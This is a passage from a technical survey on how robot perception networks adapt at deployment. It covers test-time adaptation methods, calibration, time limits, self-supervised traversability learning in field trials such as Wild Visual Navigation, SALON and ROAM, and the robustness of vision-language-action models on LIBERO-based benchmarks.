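| Tent | 17.4 | 14.5 | 10.9 |
| CoTTA | 42.7 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| CoTTA with frozen teacher | 45.1 | 42.1 | 50.3 |
| Resets every 1,000 steps | 53.3 | 46.2 | 51.5 |
| PeTTA | 46.6 | 46.3 | 55.8 |

Smaller batches hurt every method that adapts, CoTTA most. The averages may also overstate how much adaptation would help a robot, because they include artificial corruptions under which the frozen network got only 17% or 18% right, leaving a lot of room for improvement. On DomainNet-126, where the frozen network was right more than half the time, most of these methods lowered its accuracy.

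*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) introduced PeTTA and reported that it always beat resets, even resets timed exactly to the changes in conditions. In the comparison by Sójka and colleagues, resets performed much better than PeTTA with 64 images and equally well with 10. The 2023 paper combined the resets with a different adaptation method, which may explain the disagreement.

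AdaContrast, introduced in *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (2022), achieved the best result on DomainNet-126. It trains the network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image. With a frozen teacher and batches of 10, it reached 63.2%, so a gain is possible even with small batches.

A robot's frames are also unbalanced, because they show whatever is around it at the time. Suppose a channel has the value 2 on water and 0 on everything else. If the training images are 10% water, the channel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so a water pixel is normalized to (2 − 0.2)/0.6 = 3. On a flooded track with 90% water, the recalculated mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is still 0.6. A water pixel is now normalized to 0.33, close to average, so the new statistics have removed most of the evidence for water.

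Early tests avoided this problem. *Robust Test Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) points out that the settings used for Tent and CoTTA assume independently sampled images. When Sójka and colleagues sorted a stream so that images of the same class arrived together, accuracy fell with both kinds of teacher, but less with a frozen one.

Small batches are less of a problem for segmentation, since one frame contains hundreds of thousands of pixels and usually several classes. Tent scored 36.4 on Cityscapes when it adapted to each image for ten steps and reset the model before the next, slightly better than the 35.8 it scored when adapting to the whole set. Resetting also prevents collapse, but ten training steps per frame would be too slow for most robots.

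### Effect on confidence scores

Tent is designed to raise a network's confidence, so it is unsurprising that it worsens calibration. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran it on images with one fixed type of noise and found that calibration error tripled from the start of the stream to the end. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) reports that lowering entropy increases confidence faster as the corruption becomes more severe, which is the opposite of what a robot needs. A monitor that flags low confidence would raise fewer alarms the longer such a network adapted.

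Temperature scaling works poorly during adaptation because engineers fit its constant once, while the network and the images keep changing. Nam and colleagues measured five adaptation methods on three sets of corrupted images, under steady and changing corruption. With a constant fitted on the training data, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 14% and 44%, depending on the image set and whether the corruption changed.

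Their own method, SICL, reduced this to between 5% and 11%. It makes 20 variants of an image by randomly changing the mean and standard deviation of its early features, which mostly carry style, such as colour and contrast. The confidence score is the share of variants that get the same answer as the original image, so if 18 of 20 agree, the score is 0.9.

SICL then distorts the content of the features instead. A network that still gives the same answer is probably not using the content, so SICL lowers the score. If 4 of 20 content-distorted copies keep the answer, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. Running 20 variants takes a lot of extra computation, although five were enough to keep the average error below 10%. Like the method of Williams and colleagues, SICL also misses errors that persist through every variant.

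Other researchers change the training objective. AdaContrast, which does not minimise entropy, had an ECE of 0.65% on an object recognition test, compared with 2.97% for an entropy-minimising method. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends EATA by comparing the full network with randomly thinned versions of itself. When their predicted labels differ, the update lowers confidence instead of raising it. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) trains a small repair module in advance on known corruptions. Its best versions had a lower average ECE than the strongest earlier methods on every benchmark tested.

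Adaptation does not have to damage calibration when labelled training images remain available. When Li and colleagues adapted a segmentation network from GTA to Cityscapes, one standard method that uses such images cut the network's ECE from 21% to 13% before any recalibration. This kind of adaptation happens before deployment, so the robot would need images of the site in advance.

### Adapting under time limits

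All the accuracy figures so far assume that the next image waits until the network has finished adapting, but a robot's camera keeps recording. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026), presented at ICML, measured how time limits affect nine methods on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, in batches of 64 images. The frozen network took 39 ms per batch on a desktop graphics card, Tent took 97 ms, and CMF, the most accurate method without time limits, took 160 ms. Nearly all the extra time goes into the training step after each prediction, so the current prediction is ready promptly, but the computer may still be busy when the next batch arrives.

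The study tested 16 time limits on each of 15 corruptions, for a total of 240 evaluations. The limits were of three kinds. In the first, batches arrive at fixed intervals and the system loses any that it cannot process in time. In the second, an answer counts for less the later it arrives. In the third, the total time for adaptation is limited. Without time limits, CMF had been the most accurate on 10 of the 15 corruptions, but it lost in 211 of the 240 timed evaluations and did worse than the frozen network in 79.

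For batches that arrive at fixed intervals, a short calculation shows when adaptation pays. Let a₀ be the accuracy of a frozen network that is fast enough to process everything. An adapting network processes only a share α of the batches, with accuracy a on those, and every lost batch counts as wrong. Its overall accuracy is α × a, which exceeds a₀ only if

a > a₀ / α

If adaptation halves the share of batches processed, accuracy on those batches must double to match the frozen network. This is possible if the frozen network's accuracy is 18%, but not if it is 60%, because the adapted network would need 120%. The table shows the results when batches arrive as fast as the frozen network can process them.

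| Method | Share processed | Accuracy on those | Accuracy needed to match frozen | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen network | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New statistics only | 97.2% | 31.7% | 18.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 41.2% | 40.3% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| EATA without its penalty | 41.0% | 45.6% | 44.4% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 25.1% | 46.0% | 72.5% | 11.5% |

Recalculating the statistics performed best by a wide margin because it needs no training step. When batches arrived at a quarter of this speed, the methods ranked almost the same as they did without time limits.

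When total adaptation time was limited to one second per corruption, the methods with a training step used it up within about 20 batches, and the network then continued with the weights it had at that point. For all but one of these methods, accuracy afterwards was 0.1%, which is chance level with 1,000 classes. Their normalisation statistics had not settled when adaptation stopped, whereas the exception, SHOT-IM, keeps the statistics from training, and its accuracy stayed at 32%. A robot that stops adapting to save its battery should therefore go back to the original weights.

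The main tests use image classification and no robots, and the network is reset for each corruption. Counting a lost frame as a wrong answer is too harsh for a slow robot. At 2 m/s, losing every other frame only increases the distance between updates from about 40 cm to about 80 cm, and the robot's map still holds the earlier labels. The penalty is more realistic for a fast vehicle. Sreeram and colleagues also tested other networks and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and the best method again depended on the time limit.

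### Adapting only when the scene changes

One way to save time is to adapt rarely. *When to Adapt* (Antonazzi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) does this for an open-vocabulary segmentation network, which takes its list of classes as text. The system has a library of 1,626 adapters, small sets of extra weights of about 10 MB each, trained beforehand on labelled images of particular rooms or weather conditions. At the site, the software finds the adapters whose training images are most similar to the current view, as measured by CLIP image features, and merges them into the network. The system does no training on the robot, so the network never learns from its own answers and cannot collapse as Tent does.

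An earlier system, SemLA, repeats this selection for every frame. The new one does so only when a combination of three signals indicates a change:

| Signal | What the software compares |
| --- | --- |
| Visual change | The current frame's CLIP features with a running average of earlier frames |
| Adapter mismatch | The distance from recent frames to the closest loaded adapter, with the same distance just after loading |
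| Semantic drift | The classes predicted in recent frames, with those stored at earlier adaptations |

The visual-change signal is very sensitive and can fire when a person walks up to the camera, so the system adapts only if one of the other two signals also fires. Without a visual change, both of the others have to fire.

The researchers tested this on 50 random sequences, each with 16 scenes from indoor recordings and city driving. They removed the adapter trained on the scene being tested.

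| Method | mIoU | Adaptations per scene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 38.6 | 0 |
| When the network's entropy changes | 38.4 | 0.3 |
| Every 120 frames | 43.9 | 4.3 |
| Three signals | 44.8 | 3.9 |
| Every frame (SemLA) | 46.2 | 518 |

Using the three signals kept about four fifths of the gain from adapting on every frame, with less than 1% of the adaptations. Most of that saving comes from adapting rarely, since a simple timer was only 0.9 points worse. The timer had an advantage, though, because the researchers set its interval to match the number of adaptations their method made. The entropy trigger fired a few times at the start and then almost never.

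On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer built for robots, each adaptation took about 550 ms at full power, longer than it took to label a frame. With the smaller models, the system ran at 1.3 frames a second when it adapted on every frame and 4.2 when it adapted only when the three signals triggered it. The researchers also ran the system on 2,735 frames recorded indoors and outdoors on a university campus. The visual-change signal fired 42 times, and the other two signals confirmed 12 of these. The 12 adaptations took 7 seconds, while adapting on every frame would have taken 25 minutes.

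The campus test included no segmentation scores, so it shows only that the system adapted at sensible moments, such as when it left a building. The new camera's images were further from all the adapters than the benchmark images were, and the mismatch signal never fired until the researchers manually lowered its threshold from 2.0 to 1.5.

A quarry or forest track would be a harder test, since the outdoor adapters come from driving scenes and the closest one might not help. Semantic drift also depends on the network's own predictions, so if the network labels slurry as firm ground, the software detects no new class and this signal does not trigger adaptation.

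## Field trials of robots that learn on site

A robot working on site can collect labels that recorded images lack. It can drive onto a patch of ground, measure how much its wheels slip or its body shakes, and use the result to label an earlier image of that patch. People on site can also label what the robot got wrong.

### From LAGR to overnight retraining

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (LAGR) programme in the mid-2000s. *Wild Visual Navigation* (Mattamala, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a first effort to build robots that adapt in the field from labels they generate themselves. Typically, stereo cameras measured the shape of nearby ground, and a classifier then learned to recognise similar-looking ground farther away. *SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) argues that the simple image features available to such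 early systems limited their predictions.

The US Army's Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance (RCTA) relied on people for the labels. *An integrated perception pipeline for robot mission execution in unstructured environments* (Narayanan, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team prepared object detectors for a military training village, where robots had to find objects such as barrels, gas pumps and steel anti-tank obstacles. A ready-made detector covered only five of the team's object classes: people, chairs, bikes, bananas and vehicles.

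The team drove a robot through the village by remote control, in two campaigns in different seasons, and recorded more than 60,000 frames. Outside contractors drew boxes around objects of 38 classes, and team members checked the boxes. Training the final detector on 51,864 images took about four hours on four graphics cards. During field experiments, the team collected new images by day, had them labelled overnight and checked the labels the next day, so an update took at least a day and a half. Labelling one image took several minutes. At three minutes each, labelling 51,864 images would take about 2,600 hours, although the software saved much of this time by filling in boxes between neighbouring video frames.

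Choosing the right images mattered as much as collecting them. Doors and windows dominated the images, so the team dropped those that showed only very common objects and merged similar classes, such as car and truck. Mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, rose from 16.8% to 51.2%. The score for barrels rose from 35% to 65%, but the score for weapons reached only 1.8%. The test images came from the same village as the training images. The team also ran a mission at another location but reported no scores for it.

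Narayanan and colleagues doubted that remote labellers would be practical on a battlefield, and looked for ways to reduce the labelling work. To label data for estimating an object's position and orientation, a person marked points once on a 3D reconstruction of the scene, and software projected them into about 1,000 images. This took about as long as marking 10 images by hand, but it works only for objects within about 3 m, the range of the depth camera. The team also created training data by pasting cut-out images of rifles onto background images. A detector trained on these reached an average precision of 53.5%, compared with 78.7% for one trained on hand-labelled images.

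The Army is still working on ways for people to correct robots quickly. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025) describes tools that let soldiers correct a robot's behaviour through human-guided machine learning, but gives no figures. Another option is for software to group similar terrain first, so that a person only has to name the groups. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2025), in *Temporally Consistent Unsupervised Segmentation for Mobile Robot Perception*, sorted recorded off-road video into 50 groups this way. Even when the researchers used the true labels to name the groups, the mIoU on the RUGD dataset was only 34.

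### Wild Visual Navigation, step by step

Wild Visual Navigation (2023, extended in 2024) gets its training labels from the robot's own walking. The researchers tested it on ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

The system starts with a pretrained network, DINO, which stays frozen and turns each pixel of a camera image into 384 numbers. Similar-looking things get similar numbers. The software divides the image into about 100 segments and averages the numbers within each, so the robot trains on these averages instead of on about 50,000 pixels per image.

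The label comes from how well the robot's speed matches the command. If the commanded speeds forwards and sideways are v̄x and v̄y, and the measured speeds are vx and vy, then

error = ½ × ((v̄x − vx)² + (v̄y − vy)²)

τ = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (error − threshold)))

The score τ runs from 0 for impassable to 1 for fully passable, and engineers choose k and the threshold for each robot. If k is 20, the threshold is 0.15, and the command is 1 m/s straight ahead, a robot that walks at 0.9 m/s has an error of 0.005, and the ground gets a score of 0.95. If deep mud slows the robot to 0.2 m/s, the error is 0.32 and the score is 0.03.

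The forward camera can no longer see a patch of ground when the robot steps on it, so the software records the robot's footprints and projects them into images taken earlier, when the patch was still ahead. It then labels each image segment with the average score of the footprints that cover it.

Most of each image shows ground that the robot never touched. Labelling all of it impassable would teach the network that only the exact strip it walked on is safe. The system instead estimates how familiar each untouched segment is. Part of the network learns to compress and reconstruct the features of segments the robot has walked on. It reconstructs similar segments well and unfamiliar ones, such as trees or sky, badly. The confidence c is 1 when the reconstruction error is below the average for walked ground, and falls towards 0 as the error grows. With the researchers' settings, an error two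 standard deviations above the average gives c = 0.61, and six standard deviations give 0.01. Training then minimises

Σ over walked segments (prediction − τ)² + Σ over untouched segments (1 − c) × prediction²

A tree has c near 0, so training pushes its predicted score towards 0. Untouched grass that resembles walked grass has c near 1, so the second sum hardly affects it and it takes on the score of the walked grass.

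The trained part is small, with hidden layers of 256 and 32 units, and it learns on the robot's own computer while the robot walks. The software loads the newest weights every five seconds.

### What the robot did after a few minutes

Mattamala and colleagues report that their system needs less than 5 minutes of training in the field. In an Oxford park, its predictions were poor after 21 seconds of training, but after two minutes the network separated passable dirt from trees. In a wood, an operator drove the robot through dirt and grass for two minutes, and it then reached all eight goals, which the operator had deliberately placed behind trees. The learned map showed tall grass as passable, while methods based on shape marked it as an obstacle.

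In the longest test, the robot followed a park footpath in three runs of 0.55, 0.5 and 1.4 km. The system trained for less than two minutes along the path, and the researchers then switched learning off so that the robot would keep to what the operator had demonstrated. The robot mostly stayed in the middle of the path and avoided benches and pedestrians, though the operator corrected its heading at some junctions. For the 0.5 km run, the researchers loosened the settings, and the robot headed for patches of mud that looked like the path until the operator stepped in.

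ANYmal also avoided grass, which it can easily walk on, because the operator had driven it only on the path. The learned score therefore reflects both what the robot can cross and where the operator drove it. This was useful for following a path but would be a drawback if the robot had to search a field.

A person also has to drive the robot first. Sivaprakasam and colleagues object that the system penalises unvisited ground so heavily that someone must drive the robot over every type of terrain it will need to cross, and may have to repeat this for each new robot and environment.

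Hazards are a harder problem because a robot can't safely label a pond by driving into it. An unfamiliar hazard gets a low score only because it is unfamiliar. If the robot has walked on firm brown clay, nearby slurry of the same colour has c near 1 and gets the clay's score, and the robot discovers the error when its legs sink.

### Learning at driving speed

SALON tries to reduce the need for demonstrations on a full-size all-terrain vehicle. As the vehicle drives, it stores the image features of the ground under its tyres, its speed, and how rough the ride was. Accelerometers and suspension sensors measure the roughness, and the researchers had tuned this measure to match a passenger's scores. A Gaussian process predicts roughness for the ground ahead, and the planner adds a margin where the prediction is uncertain. The system also sets a speed limit for each cell of the map and raises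 it while the ride is smoother than expected.

Sivaprakasam and colleagues acknowledge that such a vehicle can learn only about ground it can physically drive on. To address this, a person clicks on one tree on the map. The system permanently stores the tree's features with a high roughness value and penalizes everything that resembles it. It also treats ground as impassable if the ground's features are far from all the groups found in earlier images.

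The team compared SALON with four other systems over five laps of a figure-eight course. One used only the shape of the ground, and another used GANav, a segmentation network. The other two were trained beforehand. "How Does It Feel?" uses a network to predict roughness, and Velociraptor learned its costs from recorded driving. The table shows totals for the five laps, except for speed, which is an average.

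| System | Safety-driver interventions | Poor route choices | Average speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape of the ground | 23 | 7 | 4.7 m/s |
| GANav | 22 | 9 | 3.6 m/s |
| How Does It Feel? | 19 | 4 | 4.0 m/s |
| Velociraptor | 4 | 8 | 4.8 m/s |
| SALON, smoother ride | 3 | 2 | 3.6 m/s |
| SALON, rougher ride allowed | 4 | 2 | 4.4 m/s |

SALON needed roughly as many interventions as Velociraptor, and a difference of one over five laps means little. More importantly, it did so with seconds of driving data, while the methods trained beforehand had used 100 to 1,000 times as much. Four of SALON's seven interventions came on the first lap, as one would expect from a system still learning. Its later laps covered ground it had already driven on, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform at a new site.

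Bu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, update even less of their system on site. They train the network beforehand on a view from above, using the vehicle's own tracks as examples of passable ground and obstacles detected by laser as examples of impassable ground. During the drive, the network stays fixed and the system updates only its prototypes, which are typical feature values of the ground the vehicle has just crossed. Ground that resembles a prototype counts as passable. The system runs 10 times a second, and the team used it in a 5.5 km autonomous drive.

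The laser supplies labels for hazards that the vehicle never touches, but only if they stand out by their shape, which a pond does not. The method also treats any ground the vehicle has crossed as safe, so a vehicle that barely gets through deep mud would count similar mud as passable.

### Forgetting

A network that keeps training on the ground under the robot can lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because updates for new ground change the same weights. Wild Visual Navigation reduces forgetting by keeping the training data from the whole mission and drawing eight images at random for each training step, but its memory use grows with the length of the mission. SALON keeps its examples in a store of fixed size. When the store is full, it deletes an example of the most common combination of terrain and speed instead of the oldest example, which keeps the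 stored terrain more varied.

*Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measured how severe forgetting can be. Its system, COTRATE, learned 11 types of terrain one after another from about 50,000 images that the team had recorded with a four-legged Spot and a wheeled Husky. COTRATE scores ground by how closely the robot's motion and motor readings resemble those from five minutes on a smooth reference surface. In tests with Spot, the network's mIoU was 8.0 without protection against forgetting. Storing and replaying 200 feature vectors raised it to 32.5.

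The system chooses the 200 vectors by repeatedly picking the candidate farthest from those already chosen, so that unusual terrain stays represented. It saves the network's outputs for these vectors, then penalises later changes in them. Also pasting stored features into unlabelled parts of new images raised the mIoU to 33.2. The mIoU was 28.3 with only 20 vectors and 31.0 with 2,000. When the system replayed the vectors at every tenth training step instead of every step, the mIoU fell to 16.0, so the replay has to run almost constantly.

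Hindel and colleagues also replaced their labels with a traction score like the one in Wild Visual Navigation, and the mIoU dropped from 33.2 to 7.9. Their test favours labels that reflect energy use, because it measures whether the network ranks terrain by how much effort the robot needs to cross it. A traction score could still keep a robot out of a ditch. The navigation results are also estimates, calculated by multiplying the distance on each terrain by the robots' average motor current there.

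Such labels are specific to one robot, as the comparison between the two robots shows. In a forest, the Husky rolled over low branches easily, while Spot's legs got stuck in them. The learned scores reflected this difference, so the planner sent the Husky through the trees and Spot around them on gravel. When the researchers swapped the two robots' networks, further training on each robot's own forest data corrected the scores.

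A robot with little memory could also generate its old data instead of storing it. In *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a second model to produce realistic terrain features like those of earlier sites, and the old prediction network labels them. Errors in the generated examples could build up with each round, so the method estimates each example's uncertainty and uses the trustworthy ones to update the generator. They report that a skid-steering robot adapted to a series of environments while keeping its performance in earlier ones. When Hindel and colleagues built the same kind of replay into their own system, its scores fluctuated strongly, probably because it had to relearn grass whenever a new type appeared.

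### Adapting the motion model instead

Some researchers leave the perception network unchanged and adapt the motion model, the software that predicts how the robot will move in response to a command. Ward, Etter and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments*, argue that a terrain label is useful only if the robot already has a model of how it moves on that terrain. A label can help a robot avoid ice, but if the only way forward crosses the ice, the planner needs a prediction of how far the robot will slide.

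Their method and VertiAdaptor (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) both learn a set of basic motion models beforehand and find the best mixture on site. Suppose one model predicts that a command will move the vehicle 1 m forward and turn it 20°, and another predicts 0.4 m and 5°. If the vehicle actually moves 0.7 m and turns 12.5°, an equal mixture of the two models fits exactly. VertiAdaptor has 24 models and calculates the mixture by least squares in about 0.3 seconds, compared with about 40 seconds for retraining part of an ordinary network.

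Xu and colleagues tested navigation in a simulator, with five attempts at each difficulty level. They compared VertiAdaptor with MAML, a method that pretrains a network so that it can adapt after a few updates.

| Successful attempts out of 5 | Low terrain | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VertiAdaptor, adapted once | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| VertiAdaptor, adapted every 5 seconds | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| MAML, adapted once | 4 | 0 | 0 |

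Adapting more often did worse on the harder terrain. The researchers explain that a mixture fitted to the last few seconds suits the ground the vehicle has just left, and can be badly wrong when the surface changes. With five attempts each, the gap between four successes and one could be chance, since two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about a fifth of the time. Adapting once also had the advantage of data sampled from the whole of the new environment, which a robot at a new site would lack.

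The only test on real terrain used 70 seconds of recorded driving by a one-tenth-scale vehicle. VertiAdaptor adapted on 28 seconds of it and predicted the vehicle's motion in the other 42. Its mean squared error for sideways movement was 0.010, compared with 0.201 for MAML. Ward and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, where it led to fewer collisions than a motion model that did not adapt.

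A robot that adapts its motion model still needs perception. VertiAdaptor's models take in the height and appearance of the ground under the vehicle, and without this information the prediction error on high terrain was about 40% larger. The data for adapting also arrive only after the wheels are on the new surface, so the method can help a vehicle handle mud but cannot help it avoid a pond.

### ROAM: ten kilometres without training on site

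Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, took the opposite approach with ROAM, a system from ETH Zurich that does no training on site. Every 10 seconds, it sends camera images to a commercial VLM over the internet. The VLM lists what is in the scene and gives each item a risk between 0 and 1. An open-vocabulary segmentation network then finds these items in the image six times a second, and the software adds up the risks:

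risk of a pixel = Σ over labels (risk of label × probability of label)

If the VLM gives paths a risk of 0.1, grass 0.5 and lakes 1.0, and the segmentation network gives a pixel probabilities of 0.7 for path, 0.2 for grass and 0.05 for lake, the remaining 0.05 goes to "other", which always has a risk of 1. The pixel's risk is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.27. A pixel that matches nothing on the list therefore gets a high risk, as long as the segmentation network assigns it mostly to "other". Two control networks, both trained in simulation, use the resulting map to steer an ANYmal robot and place its feet.

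The longest hike went from the Gornergrat station above Zermatt down to a cable car station, covering 10.1 km with 1,220 m of elevation change. The route crossed gravel, rock, a lake shore, forest and asphalt. The robot walked autonomously for 96.7% of the time. At an average of 1 m/s, the hike would last about 2.8 hours, with less than six minutes of non-autonomous operation. A second hike of 2.38 km around a lake was 97.5% autonomous.

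Both major interventions near Zermatt came at construction zones. At the first, the VLM named a fence, but the segmentation network did not mark it correctly and the robot walked into it. A better VLM alone would not have prevented this collision. At the second, the planned route drifted towards dangerous ground, and the segmentation network could not separate the path from the rough construction area. At the lake, an operator stopped the robot as it approached the water's edge, and another intervention was necessary at a turnstile.

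The VLM also provided information that a robot can't learn from driving experience. On a 1.2 km campus course, it interpreted a road works sign and marked the gravel path as risky, so the robot detoured over the grass until a second sign ended the warning. It also labelled a mannequin lying on the path as a human, and the robot walked around it, whereas a system that used only the shape of the ground stepped on the mannequin's leg.

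Miki and colleagues found that the VLM was much better at naming risks than at drawing routes. In 27 still images, paths planned on ROAM's risk map had 99% of their pixels on safe ground. When the VLM output the path itself as pixel coordinates, the share was 67% to 71%, worse than the 90% for a straight line to the goal.

ROAM and Wild Visual Navigation have nearly opposite weaknesses. A robot that treats unfamiliar things as impassable would probably have stopped at the fence, but it would also have stopped at each new surface between the gravel at the top and the asphalt at the bottom until someone drove it across. ROAM can handle new surfaces without a demonstration, but Miki and colleagues acknowledge that images alone do not separate the risks of thin ice, deep mud and loose gravel, which depend on physical contact. Labels from the robot's own steps provide that information, so the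 two approaches could complement each other.

### Few runs, chosen routes and a person ready to step in

The team ran each ROAM hike once. There were two major interventions in 10.1 km, an average of one every 5 km. If interventions occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one every 1.4 km to one every 42 km. The eight successes among the trees in Oxford are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 31%. The team repeated only one of ROAM's field tests, the mannequin test, with ten trials per condition.

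Researchers also choose the routes. ROAM followed waypoints that an operator had set on a satellite image, and software connected them using data on Swiss hiking paths. The team tested it mainly in daylight with good visibility, and not extensively at night or in heavy rain or fog. Footpaths also make the task easier because people have already found a passable way through.

The safety operator also affects the results. An intervention shows that the operator expected trouble, but not whether the robot would have stopped by itself. A system looks worse with a nervous operator than with a relaxed one, and an operator who knows which system is driving may treat the systems differently. Measuring autonomy as a percentage of time can also hide serious events. Ten seconds spent pulling a robot back from a lake lower the score of a 2.8-hour hike by 0.1%, the same as ten seconds spent correcting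 its heading at a junction.

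## How perception failures affect what robots do

A mislabelled patch of ground matters only if it changes what the robot does, which segmentation scores do not measure. Sinha and colleagues compare two mistakes by a delivery drone's detector. Missing a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed is unlikely to cause a collision, but missing a nearby tree could make the drone crash. They argue that engineers should judge an unfamiliar input by its effect on the whole system, including the planner, the other sensors and any fallback.

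### How errors accumulate

Suppose a job takes 100 decisions, each decision is right 99% of the time, and a single wrong one ruins the job. If the errors are independent, the robot has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing the job. If each decision is right 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to 90%.

The calculation is too pessimistic when the robot can correct its errors. At 4.8 frames a second, a robot that misses a puddle in one frame can detect it in the next, 0.2 seconds later. If it missed puddles in 1% of frames, independently, it would miss the same one five times in a row only once in 10 billion tries. But real misses tend to repeat, because consecutive frames look alike. Telling lasting errors from passing ones and working out how many missed detections in a row lead to failure are both open problems, according to Sinha and colleagues.

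Distribution shift also concentrates errors in particular jobs. Suppose 90% of jobs take place in clear weather and 10% in fog, with these reliabilities:

| Conditions | Reliability per decision | Jobs of 100 decisions finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear weather | 99.9% | 90% |
| Fog | 90.9% | less than 0.01% |
| All jobs | 99.0% | 81% |

The average reliability is still 99%, but the robot finishes 81% of its jobs instead of 37%. It also fails almost every job in fog. Retrying would help in clear weather, where failures are mostly random, but not in fog.

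Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, measured how much retrying helps a simulated robot arm. Their policy, the network that chooses the arm's movements, succeeded 47.0% of the time across six tasks. If failures were independent, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 95% of the time, but allowing up to five attempts raised success only to 59.1%. Bad perception is only part of the reason, because each retry started with the scene as the failed attempt had left it, and a knocked-over object is harder to pick up. When the policy also trained briefly on its own failures between attempts, success reached 63.4%. On a real arm, with up to three attempts at each of three tasks, the full method beat the standard policy by an average of 11.7 percentage points.

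### Separate modules and single networks

When a robot with separate perception and planning modules drives into a pond, an engineer can look at its map to find out which one failed. If the map shows firm ground, the perception network was wrong, and if it shows water, the planner was at fault. Other software can also check the map while the robot works. Heckman and colleagues' system, for example, rejects labels that contradict a reference.

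A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, usually several at a time. Training adjusts perception and action together, so, as with the household robot arm described earlier, engineers have no map or labels to inspect. No fixed list of classes limits what the network can respond to, but a misread image becomes visible only as a wrong movement. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking such a network from outside, for example by comparing its grasp with one from a conventional method. To find out what a VLA relies on, researchers change one thing in the scene and count how often the robot still succeeds.

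### VLA models in altered simulations

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bottle into a basket. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten VLA models on these tasks under seven kinds of change, applied one at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the models.

| Model | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Light | Background | Object layout |
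| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

Scores on the standard test predict scores in the other columns poorly. π0 scores well above π0-fast on the standard test, but π0-fast succeeds four times as often when the camera moves. Moving the camera probably lowers success so much because it changes which place on the table each pixel shows, so a movement learned for one part of the image now ends in the wrong spot.

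A camera on the robot's wrist moves with the hand, which makes it less sensitive to changes in lighting. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame, three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. With both cameras' images black, success fell to almost zero. The wrist camera therefore explains much of the models' tolerance of changed lighting.

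Several models also made little use of the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the original one. Changing the requested object from alphabet soup to tomato sauce cut success almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) explains how models can score above 90% on LIBERO without understanding the tasks. The test tasks are the training tasks, with objects shifted by amounts too small to notice. When the researchers moved the objects further or altered the task, some models' success rates fell to zero. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and the newer π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still reached for the empty spot and closed its gripper. The network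 had apparently learned a position instead of an object, like the small network that told stars from moons by which corners of the image they appeared in.

These results are much worse than the 70% that π0 scored for changed layouts in *LIBERO-Plus*, but that figure includes scenes with extra objects, which had little effect on π0, as well as scenes with moved targets, which lowered success far more.

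Newer models do better on *LIBERO-Plus*, but camera changes are still a weakness. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% success without changes and 87.8% across all seven kinds of change, slightly ahead of π0.5, but only 60.9% with the camera moved. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded in 98.3% of trials under changed light and 93.3% with new backgrounds, but 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% when the arm started in a different pose.

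An average over all seven changes can hide a nearly complete failure on one of them. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranked fourth of 14 overall but succeeded only 9.8% of the time when the camera moved. Sinha and colleagues make the same point about a household arm that trains on ten tasks. Training may sacrifice sweeping to improve dishwasher loading, which leaves a family that mostly wants sweeping with a much worse robot than the average suggests. A single score can also mix skill with robustness. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) addresses this by measuring each model's change from its own performance in unaltered scenes.

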